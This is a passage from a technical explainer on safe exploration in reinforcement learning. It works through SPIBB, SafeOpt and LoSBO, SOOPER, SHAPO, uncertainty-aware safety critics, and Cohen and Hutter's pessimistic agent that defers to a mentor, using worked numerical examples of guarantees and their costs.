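A website with 10,000 visits a day would collect the 100 samples in ten days, while a clinic with 1,000 patients a year would need a century. Both delays are long, but they would end with more data.

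An improvement that needs two rare actions in a row takes far more episodes to observe. Suppose the first action leads to a new state, where the better policy takes a second action that the benchmark also takes only 1% of the time. The sequence then appears once in 100,000 episodes, so collecting 100 examples takes about 10 million episodes.

### What repeated rounds change

The learner can run its improved policy for a while, add the new episodes to the data and look for a further improvement. In the two-step example, the first action reaches 100 samples after about 100,000 episodes. If it then has the highest estimated value and the other actions in that state also have enough samples, SPIBB will always take it. The new state then comes up in about 10% of episodes, so the second action reaches 100 samples after roughly another 100,000. Collecting 100 samples of the second action therefore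 takes about 200,000 episodes over the two rounds, compared with 10 million using the benchmark alone.

Thomas and colleagues saw this kind of benefit on MountainCar. With the t-test or the bootstrap, a single round based on 200 episodes reached a performance of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated rounds totaling 200 episodes reached between 0.7 and 0.86. The researchers explain that each better policy collects data from more rewarding parts of the problem, which tightens the lower bounds on even better policies.

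Each round is also another chance to approve a bad policy. Thomas and colleagues originally bounded the probability of at least one such mistake over k rounds by 2δ, but Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so it guarantees nothing. Keeping the total probability to 5% by splitting it equally over 20 rounds requires about 1.8 times as many trials per test, by Hoeffding's inequality. Thomas and colleagues also recommend reusing old test data in later rounds. This makes the tests much more powerful, but the old data have already influenced which policies are tested, so the guarantee is no longer exact after the first change of policy.

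SPIBB never tries an action that the benchmark never takes, however many rounds it runs. The action's count is zero, so SPIBB copies the benchmark's probability, which is also zero, and the next round adds no examples of it.

SPIBB can also fail in the two-step example if the first action leads to a higher return only when the second follows. After the first action, the benchmark takes the second only 1% of the time, and SPIBB copies that rate until it has enough samples of the second action. The first action's estimated value is therefore low. Once the first action has enough samples to count as reliable, SPIBB stops taking it and so collects no more samples of the second.

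Bad luck can have the same effect. With a minimum count of 10, SPIBB can face the same choice as the plain-average learner in the ten-trial example, which had about a 17% chance of rejecting the better arm at once. If SPIBB rejects the better action, it cuts that action's probability from 1% to zero, and later rounds add no data to correct the estimate. A higher minimum count makes this mistake less likely, but actions take longer to reach it. The looser variant can drop an action even before it reaches the minimum. Laroche and colleagues suggest that this variant may lose its advantage with several rounds, because it may then be better to keep exploring the poorly sampled actions.

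The missing data can also come from a policy other than the benchmark. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment with episodes in which the agent moved at random, so that the data included every action. SPIBB still used the original benchmark as its fallback and improved on it, although it wasn't completely safe when the minimum count was 10 or less and it had at most 20 episodes. Even the ordinary learner became safe once it had 100 random episodes. A hospital can't collect data this way, because choosing treatments at random could harm patients.

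## Expanding outward from a policy known to be safe

SPIBB is limited to the actions its benchmark takes. A learner can go further if it can assume that similar actions have similar results. A doctor who knows that a patient tolerates 20 mg of a drug has good reason to expect that 21 mg is safe, though not 200 mg. The learner can then move away from the benchmark in small steps, using the results of each step to choose the next. It has to stop when it reaches actions it can't show to be safe, even if there are better ones beyond them.

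### Certifying a setting from its neighbours

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, propose an algorithm called SafeOpt that works this way. The learner tries one setting at a time, such as a placement of electrodes on an injured spinal cord, and sees a noisy measure of how well it works. It must never try a setting whose true value is below a safety threshold h. It starts from a *seed*, which is at least one setting that the designer knows to be safe, and from a limit L on how fast the value can change between settings. If the lower confidence bound at one setting is ℓ, the learner can certify another setting at distance d as safe when

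ℓ − L × d ≥ h

Suppose a machine has eleven settings, the threshold is 0.5, and the value changes by at most 0.2 from one setting to the next. The seed is setting 2. The true values, which the learner does not know, are:

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

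To certify an adjacent setting, the learner needs a lower bound of at least 0.7 on the value of the current one. Setting 2 is worth 0.8, so its lower bound reaches 0.7 once the margin shrinks to 0.1. With the Hoeffding margin at δ = 0.05, that takes 185 trials, after which the learner may try settings 1 and 3. Setting 3 is worth 0.9, so 47 trials there are enough to certify setting 4. Certifying setting 5 from setting 4 takes about 740 trials, because setting 4 is worth only 0.05 more than 0.7.

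Repeating a safe choice is therefore useful here, unlike in the two-armed example. SafeOpt learns about a setting's neighbours by trying that setting, but only because the designer has supplied L.

The threshold h also has to be below the seed's value for the learner to expand. If h were 0.8, equal to the seed's value, the learner could never certify another setting, because L × d is above zero for every other setting. It would stay at setting 2 forever, like a conservative bandit learner with α = 0.

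### The reachable set

In the example, the learner never gets past setting 5. That setting is worth 0.6, so however often the learner tries it, it can conclude only that setting 6 is worth at least 0.4. Settings 1 to 5 form the *reachable safe set*, which contains everything the learner can certify by starting from the seed and repeating the test. The best of them is setting 3, worth 0.9. The learner never finds setting 9, which is worth 1.0.

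Sui and colleagues define the reachable set for a learner that can estimate values only to within some error ε, so they subtract ε as well as L × d. With ε = 0.1, setting 4's value no longer shows that setting 5 is safe, and the reachable set shrinks to settings 1 to 4. They point out that no algorithm with this accuracy can establish that a setting outside the set is safe, so they compare SafeOpt with the best setting inside it. They prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt gets within ε of that setting's value in a finite number of rounds without ever trying an unsafe setting.

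Setting 6 is unsafe, but the learner would stop at the same place even if setting 6 were worth 0.55. Setting 0 is worth 0.55, and the learner can't certify it either. Finer steps would help here. If the machine allowed steps of a tenth of a setting, the learner would need a lower bound of only 0.52 to take the next one. But along a single dial, finer steps can't get the learner past an unsafe stretch, however narrow, because it certifies a new point only when the value at a certified point is high enough to rule out unsafe values anywhere between the two. With two dials, there may be a safe way around the unsafe stretch.

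A second seed would solve the problem. If the designer knew that setting 8 was safe, the learner could certify setting 9 from there. It can also help to interrupt trials, which is often possible on a robot. *GoSafe* (2021) allows experiments outside the certified region and stops them early when necessary, so it can find safe regions that step-by-step expansion would miss. Its convergence proof is also about the best point it can safely reach, which may not be the best overall.

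Even within the reachable set, a learner may stop expanding unless its rule for choosing settings favors expansion. SafeOpt tracks two groups of certified settings: those that might be the best, and those that, on an optimistic estimate, might let it certify new ones. In each round it tries the setting in either group whose value is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues compared it with Safe-UCB, which tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound, on 100 random functions with 100 seeds each. SafeOpt had lower regret on average because Safe-UCB sometimes failed to try mediocre settings at the edge of the safe region and got stuck.

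Suppose settings 5 and 6 of the machine were both worth 0.75 and setting 7 were worth 0.8, so that a safe path led to setting 9. SafeOpt would keep trying setting 4 until it had the 740 or so trials needed to certify setting 5. Safe-UCB is equally pessimistic about safety, but with the same margins it would stop trying setting 4 after about 82 trials, when that setting's upper bound fell below 0.9, the value of setting 3. Only SafeOpt would therefore reach the better region.

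### Margins too wide to use

SafeOpt computes its margins with a *Gaussian process* instead of Hoeffding's inequality. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses all the trials so far to predict the value of every setting, and it gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The margin is this standard deviation multiplied by a factor, and the safety proof holds only if the factor is large enough.

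The factor in Sui and colleagues' proof is the square root of

2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)

where B limits how complicated the function can be and γ measures how much t trials can reveal about it. With B and γ both equal to 1 and δ = 0.05, the factor is already about 90 in the first round. Statisticians often use a factor of 2. Shrinking a margin of 90 standard deviations to the size of one with 2 would take about 2,000 times as much data.

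Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) warn in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that valid margins can prevent exploration completely. They report that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has instead used a convenient factor such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. They generated 100 random functions and drew 10,000 sets of noisy data from each. With a factor of 2, the true function went outside the margins somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 sets, though the number varied widely between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, and it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of the runs. The learner had a valid limit on the slope, so the failures came from the margins.

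Newer formulas give smaller factors, but the designer must still know B, or an equivalent measure of complexity, before the first trial. In Fiedler and colleagues' test functions that measure is 10, and the factor can't be lower than that. Fiedler and colleagues argue that in practice it is very hard to derive such a figure from what engineers know about a machine.

Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on the slope limit L and a known limit on the noise. If the noise never exceeds 0.05 and the learner observes 0.80 at setting 2, the true value is at least 0.75, and one trial is enough to certify setting 3. The Gaussian process still helps choose which certified setting to try next. Its factor can then be tuned without affecting safety, as *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) explains. In simulations on synthetic functions, LoSBO performed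 very well compared with other SafeOpt-type algorithms.

The outcome now depends on L. If the designer sets it at 0.4, twice the true figure, the learner needs a lower bound of 0.9 to certify a neighbour and never leaves the seed. If the designer sets it at 0.1, the learner certifies setting 6 and breaks the safety rule. The learner can't safely find L by experiment, because it would need L to tell which experiments are safe. Engineers may know L from physics or a good simulator, and Fiedler and colleagues consider it more natural to know than B.

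### SOOPER: a race car with a policy to fall back on

SafeOpt handles a few adjustable parameters, but a car that chooses its steering and throttle sixty times a second has too many possible policies for a learner to certify one by one. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, SOOPER, that instead checks each action as it comes up. It judges actions against a *prior policy*, a cautious but not very good policy that the designers have trained in a simulator or from recorded data.

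SOOPER measures reward and harm separately. The car earns reward for getting closer to its goal and incurs cost for hitting obstacles or leaving the track. The expected total cost of an episode must stay below a fixed safety budget. This budget doesn't grow when the learner defers, unlike the exploration budget in conservative bandits.

Before each action, the agent adds up:

1. the cost it has incurred so far in the episode
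2. the cost it expects if it takes this action and then lets the prior policy drive
3. a penalty for its uncertainty about what will happen along the way

If the total is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy chooses.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the car has incurred a cost of 3. The agent considers driving through a gap between two tyres. It expects a further cost of 4 and adds a penalty of 5 because it has never driven there. The total is 12, which exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. If data from nearby driving later reduce the penalty to 2, the total falls to 9 and the agent can try the gap. The agent only has to show that the prior policy could still take over at an acceptable cost after the next action, not that its whole plan is safe, so it can enter places that the prior policy would avoid.

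The agent plans in a learned model of the car, where crashes do no harm. A simulated drive ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there. It can therefore score higher by finding routes on which the prior policy doesn't take over. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain, although the same uncertainty makes an action count as more dangerous when the real car is about to take it. As a result, the agent heads for unfamiliar places but turns back when it can't show that they are safe enough.

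### What SOOPER's guarantee covers

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. A single unlucky drive can still exceed it. They also prove that regret over N episodes is at most of order

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much the data can reveal about the car's dynamics. The comparison is with the best policy that satisfies the true constraint, whereas SafeOpt's is with the best setting it can reach. If Γ grows very slowly, as it does when the dynamics are very smooth, the average loss per episode goes to zero and the agent can't defer to an inferior prior policy forever. The power of 7/2 makes this a demanding condition, since the bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N.

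The assumptions are largely what closes the gaps that stop SafeOpt. The prior policy's cost must be limited from every state, not just the usual starting points, so that the agent can't reach a state the prior policy can't handle. The prior policy must also vary its actions at random, so that deferring to it produces data on other actions. And the best safe policy must leave some of the budget unused.

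In theory, the weight on the uncertainty penalty must be very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state described by four numbers, a noise level of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a modest confidence factor of 2, Wendl and colleagues' formula gives a weight of about 5,900. An uncertainty of 0.02 about the next step then adds nearly 120 to the predicted cost, although the highest possible total is 100. An agent with that weight would defer almost all the time until its model was extremely accurate. In the experiments, the weight was tuned, and the uncertainty came from disagreement between several neural networks. The good safety record is therefore evidence about the tuned system, as it is for SafeOpt with a factor of 2.

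### The experiments with SOOPER

On the real car, the task was to reach a goal behind three tyres. Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy in a simulator and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. By the end of training, SOOPER earned roughly twice the prior policy's reward, and it satisfied the constraint throughout. In another test, they trained the prior policy on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, about ten minutes of driving. SOOPER again improved on it without breaking the constraint.

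SOOPER was also tested on five simulated tasks in which the prior policy had learned under slightly wrong physics. It stayed within the cost limit in all five, and on each task its reward matched or beat that of every other method that stayed within the limit.

To test the effect of pessimism, Wendl and colleagues varied the weight on the uncertainty penalty in a task where a cart has to swing up a pole without leaving a marked range. Higher weights made the agent satisfy the constraint more reliably but slightly reduced its reward. The agent kept learning at high weights, and none of the weights they tried made it defer permanently, though this is one task with a fairly simple machine.

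When the bonus for uncertainty was too small, the agent explored too little and failed to expand the range of policies it could show to be safe. When the bonus was too large, the agent spent too much time exploring and earned less reward over the run. The quality of the prior policy mattered less than one might expect. In a navigation task, three prior policies with different degrees of caution all led to the same near-optimal performance.

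### Pessimism that grows or fades with experience

In SOOPER, the penalty shrinks as the model improves. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of schedule with one in which pessimism increases. Its method has no fallback policy and does not certify anything in advance. The agent starts from a random policy and makes mistakes, and the method is meant to reduce their number.

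To update the agent's policy, SHAPO first looks for a policy that performs worse, within a small, fixed distance of the current one. It then works out which change would most improve that worse policy and applies the change to the current one. This gives rare unsafe actions more influence on the update and rare good actions less. In a simplified case with a distance setting of 0.005, an unsafe action three standard deviations from the policy's average has about 30% more influence than usual, while an equally rare good action has about 24% less.

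Mani and colleagues show that the distance corresponds to a level of pessimism. Given n independent observations, a distance D amounts to preparing for a result so bad that its probability is α, where D = z²/(2n) and z is the matching point on the bell curve. The designer can hold either D or α fixed. The table uses D = 0.0001, the value that most often worked best, and α = 5%:

| Steps of experience | α if D stays at 0.0001 | D if α stays at 5% |
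|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.00135 |
| 10,000 | 8% | 0.000135 |
| 100,000 | 0.0004% | 0.0000135 |
| 10 million | practically zero | 0.000000135 |

Pessimism fades quickly when α is fixed, as in an ordinary confidence bound. Mani and colleagues searched for good values of D between 0.00001 and 0.001, and found that very small ones have no effect. At α = 5%, D falls below that range after about 135,000 steps, or 1.4% of a 10-million-step run. They prefer a fixed D, which keeps the agent fairly bold when it knows little and makes it more cautious later. They also note that successive steps are so similar that they provide far less independent evidence than their number suggests, so the percentages in the table shouldn't be taken literally.

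In the tests, both schedules gave a better trade-off between reward and cost than the same algorithm without SHAPO. On one navigation task, α values of 1% and 40% both worked well. At 40%, D drops out of the useful range after about 3,000 steps, so lasting pessimism can't explain the whole improvement. Part of the improvement may come from SHAPO's smoothing of the agent's estimates of future reward, which raised returns in a separate test. The comparison doesn't show which schedule is better, but it gives no sign that either stops the agent from learning.

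### When every action looks dangerous

Caution can also stall a learner by hiding the differences between actions. Many safe-learning agents use a *safety critic*, a neural network that predicts the future cost of an action. A conservative safety critic is designed to overestimate this cost, in case its predictions are too low for some dangerous actions. But if the critic predicts a cost of about 8 for every action, the agent can't tell how to change its actions to reduce the cost, and it stops improving.

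Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, propose the Uncertain Safety Critic, which concentrates the overestimation where the network is uncertain. It doubles the weight for actions whose predicted cost is above average. It also corrects the most uncertain predictions by filling in values from similar cases that it can predict with confidence. The table gives average reward, followed by average cost, on four of their six tasks:

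| Task and cost limit | No safety critic | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 (5) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

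Caution reduces reward most clearly in CarButton2, where only the plain critic keeps the cost below 5, and it loses two thirds of the reward. The uncertain critic recovers all of the reward but exceeds the cost limit. Its average cost is over the limit in all four of these tasks and under it in the other two.

Bethell and colleagues' headline result is that their new critic cut safety violations on CarButton1 by about 40% compared with an agent that had no safety critic. The conservative critic had a lower cost than the new one on that task, though the results varied so much between episodes that the difference may mean little. There is stronger evidence that the new critic preserves useful differences. In CarGoal2, its error in predicting how cost changes from place to place was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the plain critic and 1.95 for the conservative one.

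Reducing uncertainty can still lower reward, as it did in HalfCheetah, a running robot with a speed limit. A version of the method without the correction step earned a reward of 6.64 with a cost of 0.62. The correction cut the cost by two thirds and the reward by 43%.

### Whether the learner can ever drop its fallback

SAILR, an algorithm that Wagener and colleagues published in 2021, trains an agent alongside a backup policy that steps in when an action looks too risky. Each intervention ends the training episode, so the agent learns to avoid triggering interventions. If they eventually stopped, the agent might no longer need the backup. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR's performance guarantee depends on the probability of intervention going to zero, without formal conditions under which it does.

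SOOPER makes some progress on this question. Its proof shows that the performance lost to unnecessary fallbacks shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. In the cart-and-pole and simulated race-car tasks, the agent used its prior policy less and less over training. When simulated drives did not end at the fallback, the agent received no signal that it had triggered the prior policy, and its costs stayed high.

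The kind of fallback also affects how fast the agent learns. Wendl and colleagues made a navigation task harder by halving the size of the goal, and compared their prior policy with a simple backup that brakes. With the braking backup, the agent stayed safe but learned more slowly. The prior policy already encoded a rough way to reach a goal, so each takeover also produced useful data. Agents that had a fallback but learned their own policy from scratch did not converge within 200 episodes.

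A fallback that the agent rarely uses may still be essential. SOOPER's safety theorem covers the agent together with its prior policy, not the agent's own policy running alone. If the prior policy takes over once in 1,000 episodes and prevents a crash each time, removing it would lead to about ten crashes in 10,000 episodes. After 1,000 episodes without an intervention, the designer could conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the intervention rate is below about 0.3%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the designer would need about 30,000 episodes without an intervention, all under the conditions in which the agent will later work alone.

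## Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent and its mentor

SafeOpt and SOOPER can try unfamiliar actions because their designers assume that similar actions have similar results. In a complicated enough environment, that assumption may fail, and the agent may never see the same situation twice. Cohen and Hutter designed an agent for this harder case, in which the environment never resets, may respond to anything in the past, and may contain traps from which nobody can recover. The agent can defer to a mentor, which may be a human or a policy known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event by itself, whether that event would be disastrous, harmless, or useful.

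### How the agent chooses between acting and deferring

The agent starts with a list of *world-models*, which are hypotheses about the environment. Each one gives the probability of every observation and reward after any history and action. The list may be infinite, and each model on it has a positive prior weight. The agent has a similar list of mentor-models, which are hypotheses about the mentor's policy. Rewards and policy values both lie between 0 and 1.

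At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the weights of the world-models by Bayes' rule. It updates the mentor-models too, using only the actions that the mentor chose.
2. It ranks the world-models by weight and selects them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest value under any selected model. It adopts the policy whose lowest value is highest, and calls that worst-case value Y.
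4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and calculates the value X of the mentor's policy if both are correct.
5. It draws a random margin Z, which is always above zero. In Cohen and Hutter's example, Z can fall anywhere between 0 and 2 with equal probability.
6. It defers if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

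The confidence threshold is β. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic" because it prepares for the worst model in a set that covers 95% of its beliefs.

Suppose the agent plans routes for a delivery van and has only four world-models. It can take a new road or the usual road, and it knows that the mentor always takes the back streets. The last three columns give the value of each route:

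| World-model | Weight | New road | Usual road | Back streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the new road is fast | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B: the new road is fast but busy | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C: the area often floods | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D: all rewards are about to stop for good | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's behaviour depends heavily on β:

| β | Selected models | Agent's own choice | Worst-case value | Probability of deferring |
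|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | A, B | New road | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.95 | A, B, C | Usual road | 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.99 | A, B, C, D | None | 0 | 100% |

The 9% in the middle row comes from steps 4 to 6. The agent draws model A or B with probability 0.9, which puts the mentor's value at 0.7, or 0.2 above the agent's own worst case. The margin Z is below 0.2 with probability 0.1, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. At β = 0.99, model D enters the set. It has only 3% of the weight, but every policy has a value of zero under it, so the agent must defer.

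### Why the deferring dies away

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of their agent's own policy approaches at least the value of the mentor's (Corollary 6) and the probability of deferring approaches zero (Corollary 7). The two-armed pessimist had no such guarantee, because its deferrals gave it no data about the unknown arm. Cohen and Hutter's agent compares itself with the mentor, and each deferral gives it data on what the mentor does.

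The proof starts from the fact that, as data accumulate, each world-model either loses its weight or comes to predict the results of the agent's actual behaviour as accurately as the true model does. Eventually, all the selected models agree about those results, so the worst case among them is close to the truth.

Now suppose the mentor's policy were better than the agent's by some fixed amount, again and again. The true world-model and the true mentor-model keep a weight above some positive minimum, so the agent would keep drawing that pair, and Z would sometimes be small enough for it to defer. It would keep collecting data on the mentor's policy, including runs of two, three or more deferrals. Eventually, all the selected models would correctly value the mentor's next k actions. Because the agent maximises the worst-case value, it would already have chosen those actions if they were better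 than its own.

Any advantage the mentor still had would have to come more than k steps later. The same argument works for every k, and later rewards are discounted more heavily, so the advantage must shrink to zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, rewards more than about 460 steps away can contribute less than 1% of the value. Corollary 7 follows because the agent defers by choice only if the mentor's value exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than Z, and as that gap closes, fewer values of Z are small enough for it to defer.

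Even if the probability of deferring goes to zero, the agent can still defer infinitely many times, just as the trials in the two-armed example became rarer but never stopped. Cohen introduced the agent in an online post in February 2020. In a comment there, Rohin Shah summarised the result for the Alignment Newsletter as "finitely many" queries, which is more than the paper proves.

### What the proofs assume, and how long the agent may take

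The true environment must be on the list of world-models, and the mentor's true policy must be on the list of mentor-models. A designer can make this nearly certain by listing, roughly, every environment that a computer could simulate, but nobody can carry out the agent's calculations, even approximately, for a list that large.

Real rewards must also stay above some positive minimum. The agent's models can still predict a reward of zero, as model D does, but the agent never receives one. The worst-case value it assigns to its actual behaviour approaches the true value, which is above the minimum, so the worst case is zero only finitely many times and forced deferral ends. According to Cohen's post, without this assumption the performance results would fail but the safety results would still hold.

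The mentor has to be available whenever the agent asks, but it doesn't have to be good at the task. It also doesn't have to recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter see this as an advantage over designs in which a human watches and intervenes, because a person who might never cause a complicated disaster by accident could still fail to see one coming when a machine sets it up.

None of these assumptions limits how long the agent takes. Cohen and Hutter say they know of no finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments, apart from bounds on prediction errors. Regret bounds are impossible there because one early mistake can lead the agent into a trap.

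A simple case shows how much the wait can vary. Suppose the agent puts a weight of one half on the true model, in which rewards continue. It spreads the other half over models in which rewards stop for good on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on, with a weight of 1/(2d(d + 1)) for day d. Each day with a reward rules out one of these models. After n such days, the true model has a weight of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Until this weight exceeds β, the selected set also includes the model in which rewards stop the next day, so the worst-case reward is zero and the agent defers.

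| β | Days of forced deferral |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.999999 | about 1 million |
| 0.99999999 | about 100 million |

A hundred million days is about 270,000 years. If the weights instead halved from each day to the next, 27 days would be enough at the highest β in the table. The delay therefore depends on the prior weights as well as β, and the two corollaries cover both cases. Cohen expects the general pattern to hold, and writes in his post that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act.

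### The level of pessimism that safety requires

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result, Theorem 11, concerns any event E that has not yet happened, such as an explosion. With at least the following probability, the agent will never take an action that makes E happen for the first time:

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here μ is the true world-model and w(μ) is its prior weight. The number c_E is smaller for events that are harder to specify. If c_E × w(μ) is one in a million, a 99% assurance requires 1 − β = 10⁻⁸, or β = 0.99999999. At β = 0.99, the formula gives a large negative number, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

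These figures come from the proof. For every event E that the theorem covers, the agent's list includes a variant of the true model, μ_E, which is identical to the true model until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. c_E is the variant's prior weight divided by the true model's, so c_E × w(μ) is the variant's prior weight.

If the variant is in the selected set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks an action with a higher worst-case value or, if there isn't one, defers to the mentor. The models left out of the set have a combined weight below 1 − β, so the variant is in the set whenever its weight is above 1 − β.

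With a prior weight of one in a million, 1 − β just below 10⁻⁶ would be enough if the weights never fell. But misleading data can temporarily reduce the true model's weight, and the variant's weight falls with it. The probability that the true model's weight ever drops to a hundredth of its initial value is at most 1%, so to be 99% sure that 1 − β is small enough, the designer has to make it a hundred times smaller than 10⁻⁶.

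| 1 − β | Guaranteed probability that the agent never causes E first |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ or more | No guarantee |
| 10⁻⁷ | 90% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% |

These levels of pessimism are sufficient for safety, but a less pessimistic agent could also be safe, even though the theorem wouldn't show it.

Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent chooses any. Suppose the one-in-a-million figure is the product of w(μ) = 0.001 and c_E = 0.001. If the demonstrations raise the true model's weight to 0.5, then 1 − β can be 5 × 10⁻⁶, 500 times larger than before. The factor c_E stays the same however long the demonstrations last, unless the mentor causes E.

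The theorem is unusually broad because the designers don't have to define the disaster or be able to recognise it. They only need a limit on how much computation it would take to tell whether it has happened. But the protection depends on the mentor, who can still cause the event. Once the mentor has done so, the theorem gives no assurance that the agent won't cause it too. The theorem also covers each event separately, so if ten events each have a 99% assurance, their joint assurance is only 90%.

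Causing an event E immediately is also different from setting it in motion. Cohen points out in his post that "taking an action that will probably lead to E" is itself an event, and the theorem can cover it. But recognising this event may take much more computation than recognising E, so it may fall outside the class of events that the designer planned for.

### Why a harmless novelty stays off limits

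The proof of Theorem 11 does not depend on E being bad. Suppose E is the first time the van crosses a new bridge, which is safe. The list of world-models contains the true model and a variant in which crossing the bridge ends all rewards. On every day when nobody crosses, both models make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule changes their weights by the same factor, and their ratio is still c_E after ten million deliveries over the old bridge.

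If β is high enough to keep the variant in the selected set, the agent won't choose to cross. It is then stuck in the same way as the two-armed pessimist, because only a crossing could provide evidence against the variant. Data from elsewhere can't help, even if they leave the agent almost certain about everything else in its environment.

The mentor can break the deadlock by crossing the bridge. One crossing followed by a positive reward rules out the variant, which predicted a reward of zero with certainty. Less extreme models may take longer to rule out. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the truth and to a model in which each crossing has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. It needs 28 safe crossings before the true model's weight exceeds 0.95, and 175 before it exceeds 0.99999999. In this example, if the mentor crosses regularly, even extreme pessimism makes the agent wait only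 about six times as long to use the bridge. If the mentor never crosses, the agent will keep avoiding the bridge.

A designer can't use β to prevent disasters while allowing equally simple harmless novelties, because the theorem applies to both in the same way. Suppose a model's prior weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. An event that takes 20 bits to specify then has a c_E of about one in a million. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid a 20-bit disaster will, with at least the same assurance, avoid every harmless or useful novelty that takes 20 bits or fewer. The more complicated the disaster the designer wants to rule out, the higher β must be, and the more novelties the agent will avoid.

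Cohen and Hutter draw a general conclusion from the theorem and call it "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero, provided the agent's class of models is rich enough to identify such actions. This is reassuring if the mentor avoids an action because it is dangerous, but if the mentor has merely never thought of the action, the agent loses whatever it would have gained by taking it.

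### Improving among things the mentor already does

The agent can still do better than a mentor who takes both good and bad actions. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, heads and tails. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. Theorem 15 implies that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, for any value of β.

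Their proof uses the guarantee that the agent does at least as well as the mentor from every late enough point onward, not just on average. Whenever the agent chooses tails, it falls behind and must soon make up for it with extra heads. Alternating between tails and heads is not enough, because the tails comes first and earlier rewards count for more.

This argument guarantees only a very small improvement. With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula in the proof gives a long-run share of heads of at least about 50.07%, which would raise the average reward from 0.75 to about 0.7503. The agent may do much better. If all its world-models assign a fixed reward to each action, it knows both rewards once it has seen each action, and it will then choose heads every time and earn 1.

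Cohen and Hutter wanted to know whether an extremely pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor, and the example shows that it doesn't have to. The mentor tries both actions, so the agent can learn to prefer the better one without doing anything new. SPIBB improves on its benchmark similarly, by shifting probability between actions that already have enough examples.

For more realistic tasks, Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument. They reason that an agent with almost no pessimism should clearly outperform humans, so a more pessimistic one should still do somewhat better than humans, unless performance drops suddenly as pessimism rises. They also suggest, hesitantly, that humans "very often" fail to exploit patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real. A 99% pessimistic agent could be expected to use those patterns.

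However, their safety theorem may require far more than 99%, and in the example above it required 99.999999%. If the agent can test a pattern repeatedly, reaching the higher threshold takes only modestly more evidence. Suppose a coincidence would match each new observation half the time, and the agent starts at even odds. It then takes 7 matches to become 99% sure that the pattern is real and 27 to become 99.999999% sure. But if using the pattern means doing something that has never been done, the matches don't establish whether the new act is safe. The informal argument is therefore most convincing for mentors who have the right actions in their repertoire but use them badly.

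### Mentee, which defers in order to learn

The guarantees about performance and deferral don't depend on pessimism. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent called Mentee that has both guarantees but isn't pessimistic. When Mentee acts by itself, it maximises its expected reward, averaged over all its world-models. It defers when it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor.

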